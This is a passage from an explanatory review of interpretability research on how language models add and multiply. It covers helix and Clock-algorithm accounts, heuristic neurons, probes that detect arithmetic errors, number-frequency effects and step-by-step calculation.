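The MLPs supply nearly all of the information about the answer's rough size. The attention heads supply most of the remainder information, but the MLPs must hold some of it too, since removing the fast waves from both did far more damage than removing them from the heads alone. The errors fit this account, as removing the slow waves from the MLPs made the model miss by 10, 50 or 100 while still getting the last digit right, and removing the fast waves from the attention heads made it miss by less than 6.

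Zhou and colleagues looked for the same signs in models without extra training on sums. Multiples of 10 made up 93% of the errors for GPT-J, 73% for Phi-2 and 100% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. This is weaker evidence, because a person who forgets to carry in column addition is also wrong by 10 or 100.

A transformer can add fairly well without the waves. The copy of GPT-2-XL that learned addition from scratch didn't use them and still got 94.4% of answers right. Its wrong answers were often off by one.

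### The helix and the clock

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed a more complete account of the calculation. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Without extra training, the models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right, respectively.

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" describes each number's vector with a straight line, along which the vector moves as the number grows, and four circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. A line and one circle make a helix, like a spiral staircase. The description needs only nine quantities per number, one for the line and two for each circle.

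Kantamneni and Tegmark used activation patching to test whether the models use this structure. For example, the method runs the model on 47 + 38 and stores the vector of 47, then runs it on 12 + 38 and replaces the vector of 12 with the stored one. If the stored vector carries what the model needs, the score of 85 should rise. They also tried replacing the stored vector with the helix's approximation of it. In GPT-J, the full vector raised the score of the right answer by 8.34, and the helix raised it by 7.21. The best general-purpose summary of the same size raised it by 6.13, and a smooth polynomial curve by only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no such effect.

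The general-purpose summary beat the helix when GPT-J multiplied by 1.5 or divided by 5, so number vectors must contain something besides the helix that the model uses for those tasks.

The researchers call the calculation the Clock algorithm, because adding two numbers on a circle is like moving the hand of a clock. In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices of the two numbers to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn these helices into a helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into an answer.

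Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the operation that combines the two addends' helices into the sum's helix. They suspect the models use the trigonometric identity above, but they observed only the inputs and outputs of those MLPs. The sum's helix also had less influence on the answer in Llama 3.1 than in the other two models.

Later work found the same mechanism outside ordinary sums. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes research by Feucht and colleagues in which Llama 3.1 8B answered questions such as "What month is six months after August?" with the same base-10 machinery it uses for addition. This is surprising because models also represent the months on a circle of 12. *a geometric calculator*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, works through the example. August is month 8, so the model adds 6 and 8 on several circles at once, and its positions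 on those circles together represent 14. It then has to convert 14 to February.

### Many simple rules

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with two versions of Llama 3, and reached a different conclusion. It looked at single neurons and found a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules.

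"Arithmetic Without Algorithms" uses 226 − 68 = 158 as its running example. One neuron in layer 24 of Llama 3 8B is active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond when the first number is even, when the answer has a certain remainder after division by some number, or when the two numbers are equal. The neurons that are active for 226 − 68 each raise the score of 158 a little, and together they put it ahead of every other number.

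About 200 neurons in each of the middle and late layers (roughly 1.5% of the total) were enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic. The researchers could assign 91% of these neurons to at least one type of rule. The criterion was loose, since a neuron matched a rule if somewhat more than 60% of the problems that activated it overlapped with those the rule predicted.

They tested the rules by switching neurons off. When they disabled all neurons of one type, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 points on problems to which that type's rule applied, and by less on other problems. They then disabled neurons of several types at once, choosing those whose rules applied to the problem at hand. In Pythia, disabling 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero, while disabling randomly chosen neurons reduced it much less.

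Nikankin and colleagues found that more rule neurons applied to the problems the model got wrong than to those it got right, contrary to their suspicion that it fails when too few rules apply. But on the problems it got wrong, those neurons raised the score of the right answer slightly less in total. Saved copies of Pythia from different stages of training showed the rules building up gradually, with no sign that they had replaced an earlier method.

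These tests show that the neurons matter and that each matters most for the problems its rule describes. They don't show that the rules are independent, because switching off parts of a single coordinated procedure would also impair some problems more than others.

### The same neurons in symbols, text and code

A model can solve an arithmetic problem in one form and fail it in another. Llama 3 8B got 75.4% of 2,520 multiplications right when they were written as bare symbols, 96.9% as Python code and 65.3% as short word problems. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested whether the model uses the same neurons for all three forms in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*

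For each of the three forms, the researchers ranked the late-layer neurons by their effect on the answer, then kept those that ranked high in all three. For addition and subtraction, 100 to 500 shared neurons per layer were enough to restore almost full performance with all other late-layer neurons held at their average activity. Disabling only the shared neurons quickly ruined performance, while disabling equally many random ones had little effect.

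They then took problems the model had solved in one form but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. With about 50 neurons per layer, this corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80% to 85% of those in multiplication.

Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from different activity in one shared circuit, not from separate circuits. The copying test only weakly supports this. The copied neurons write out the answer, and the successful run had already worked it out for the same two numbers, so copying them may simply deliver the answer regardless of where the failed run went wrong. The mistake could have happened earlier, for instance if attention heads brought the wrong information to the last token.

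The shared neurons may not follow identical rules either. Only 30.6% of them fell under exactly the same types of rule in all three forms, though the overlap was well above chance. Each word problem also involved a single operation, so the results offer little evidence about altered word problems, where solvers often choose the wrong numbers or operation.

### A quantity the network holds but does not use

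Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, examined a different inference, from what a probe can read to what the network does. They trained three small transformers to give one digit of a number in another base. In base 16, for example, 255 has the digits 15 and 15. For a number N, a base B and a digit position D, the answer is

⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

where the brackets mean rounding down and "mod B" means the remainder after division by B. The formula suggests an obvious procedure: compute B^D, divide, round down and take the remainder. The networks got 99.83% of new combinations of N and B right.

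Linear probes seemed to confirm that the networks follow this procedure. The probes recovered B^D perfectly from the vector of the token for D, and N / B^D with an R² of 0.96. A linear formula applied directly to N, B and D reached an R² of only 0.50 for N / B^D.

Darade and Thorat then replaced what the answer positions read from that token with what they would have read in another prompt. If the answer positions took the quotient from the token, substituting from a prompt with a different N or B should have changed the answer, but it never did. When the other prompt differed only in D, the network gave that prompt's answer 99.84% of the time. The answer positions used the token only to determine which digit to report, although the quotient could also be read from it.

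Some of these quantities were also easy to decode from networks with random weights, as number values were from the untrained character network of 2019.

The networks were small and the task wasn't addition. The networks may also calculate the quotient at the answer positions, which the researchers did not fully analyse. But the result limits what a successful probe can prove. The repaired embeddings in Llama 3 1B and the helix patches in GPT-J are stronger evidence than a probe score because changing the vectors also changed the answers. Wallace and colleagues did not try this with BERT's number vectors.

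### Reading errors before they appear

A network can contain the correct answer even when it outputs a wrong one. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, gave three-digit addition problems to Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. They trained some probes on the vector of the equals sign to predict the first digit of the model's answer, and others to predict the first digit of the correct answer. Both exceeded 90% accuracy in the last layers, even though the model got half of the problems wrong.

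The probes might have done the addition themselves. To check, the researchers trained probes on layer 5, which could read the digits of the two numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy. Probes for the sum succeeded only in much later layers, so they must have relied on work the model had done in between. Still, the first digit of a three-digit sum depends mostly on the sum's rough size, so a probe that recovers it may be reading a good estimate rather than the exact answer.

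Sun and colleagues detected errors with over 90% accuracy, either by comparing the two predictions or by training a probe directly on whether the model was right. Such a detector would be less useful on a model that rarely fails. If a model gets 98% of its sums right and the detector is right 90% of the time on both correct and incorrect sums, then in a thousand sums it will flag 18 of the 20 errors, along with 98 correct answers.

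The detectors also worked on written-out solutions to word problems, reaching about 85% without further training. When a detector flagged a step, the researchers prompted the model to redo it. The best prompts corrected 21 of the 178 wrong steps (11.8%) and left unchanged all 22 correct steps that the detector had flagged by mistake.

### How often a number occurs

Before these studies of mechanism, the strongest evidence that language models recall sums instead of calculating them was statistical. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) counted how often numbers occur in the Pile, the public text collection GPT-J was trained on, and compared the model's accuracy on the most frequent tenth of numbers with its accuracy on the least frequent tenth.

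With two solved examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 35.9% of multiplications right, with a gap in accuracy of 77.6 percentage points between frequent and rare numbers. It got 88.2% of additions right, with a gap of 16.8 points. The gap disappeared in one task, converting decades to years, which only requires appending a zero. With eight examples, GPT-J got 99.6% of those conversions right.

The researchers doubted that a model with such gaps was reasoning, but they did not claim that number frequency caused the gaps. Frequent numbers are often small or round, which can make the arithmetic easier (20 × 7 is easier than 23 × 7, for example). Easier arithmetic can't explain all of the gaps, since GPT-J scored more than 20 points higher on multiplications with 24 than with 23.

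Later work makes it unlikely that models add by simply recalling sums. Researchers found the helix and the rule neurons in GPT-J, among other models, and both work across many sums. A number's frequency could still affect how precisely a model learns its vector, which would also produce a gap in accuracy between common and rare numbers.

In newer models, the accuracy gap between common and rare numbers must be small for short additions. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* reports that Llama 3 8B got 0.24% of sums wrong on numbers below 500, and Phi 4 got 0.00% wrong. Even if all of Llama 3 8B's errors involved the rarest tenth of first numbers, the error rate for that tenth would be only 2.4%. The same argument doesn't apply to multiplication, where Llama 3 8B still made many errors on bare symbols. None of the later studies described here repeated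 the frequency comparison for multiplication.

### An algorithm or a set of heuristics

*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides research on how language models add numbers into two camps, algorithmic and heuristic. Researchers in the algorithmic camp hold that a model applies one procedure, such as the Clock algorithm, to all its inputs. The clearest support for this view comes from small transformers.

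Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, trained a two-layer transformer to add modulo 59, so 40 + 30 gives 11. The numbers could appear directly or through variables, as in "c = 1, c + 3". They kept about 30% of all number pairs out of the training data in every form, and the model got 99.4% of those pairs right. The same MLP did the addition with or without variables. This MLP and the weights that feed it gave the right answer for 99.94% of all pairs without the rest of the network. The network must have learned something more general than a table of the sums it saw in training, because such a table would have no entries for the missing pairs.

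Small transformers can also learn to work digit by digit. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, found that a one-layer transformer processed the digits in parallel streams, using different methods for different positions. But a network trained only on addition may learn a procedure that a general language model never needs. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) reports that a small transformer trained on multiplication builds an explicit representation of the carry when spaces separate the answer's digits. It notes that the training data of large models never required them to carry systematically.

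Nikankin and colleagues argue that large models add using heuristics rather than an algorithm. Their stronger evidence comes from neurons, where they found many partial rules and no single procedure. They also argue that a real algorithm would work for all problems in its range, whereas Llama 3 8B fails on some of them. This argument isn't decisive, because a network that applies an algorithm to slightly imprecise vectors would also make mistakes.

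The account based on lines and circles and the account based on heuristics may describe the same neurons. Nikankin and colleagues would class a neuron that reads the sum's position on the circle of 2 as a remainder rule, because it responds to all even answers, and one that reads the line or the circle of 100 as a range rule, because it responds to a range of answers. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found parts of the network that specialise in single digit positions and suggests that heuristic neurons may be pieces of these circuits, though it examined only a few neurons. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) also allows that exact calculation and heuristics may coexist in one model, although a combination of heuristics best explained its results on comparing quantities.

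Simple heuristics can also give exact answers when they work together. For example, two rules could determine whether an answer is odd or even, five its remainder after division by 5, and a hundred which range of ten it falls in, such as 80 to 89. For 47 + 38, the answer is odd, a multiple of 5 and between 80 and 89, so it must be 85. These 107 rules can identify every answer from 0 to 999, which covers 500,500 addition problems. They are not a table of stored sums, because each rule has to take both numbers into account. The rules in real models are less tidy.

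The two positions predict different behaviour outside the range. Rules for ranges up to 999 don't help with an answer of 7,320, whereas column addition works at any length. Most of the studies of large models did not test this, because they used only answers that fit in a single token. Behavioural tests are more informative here. GenBERT and T5 fail on numbers longer than their training examples, which favours the view that what models learn is tied to a range. For short sums, none of these experiments distinguishes a noisy clock from a well-coordinated set of rules.

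### Written steps and calculators

Writing out the steps lets a model stay within the range where it adds well. To add 4,731 and 2,589 in columns, it needs only four short sums:

1. 1 + 9 = 10, so write 0 and carry 1.
2. 3 + 8 + 1 = 12, so write 2 and carry 1.
3. 7 + 5 + 1 = 13, so write 3 and carry 1.
4. 4 + 2 + 1 = 7, which gives 7,320.

When a model writes out an addition line by line, the carry appears in the text, where attention heads can copy it, so the model can use it even though it may never have learned to handle carries internally. The written procedure is an algorithm in the ordinary sense, even if a set of heuristics produces each line.

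The drawback is that any step can go wrong. If each step were 99.76% accurate, as Llama 3 8B is on additions below 500, a 100-step calculation would come out right about 79% of the time (0.9976¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.79). Single-digit sums are probably more reliable, but long calculations still need very accurate steps or some way to catch errors.

When a network uses a calculator, it only has to choose the operation and copy the numbers correctly. This is why T5 solved most of its word problems when a program did the arithmetic and hardly any when it wrote the answers itself. Outside researchers can't always tell whether a commercial model did the arithmetic itself or used a hidden calculator, as with GPT-5's long multiplications.
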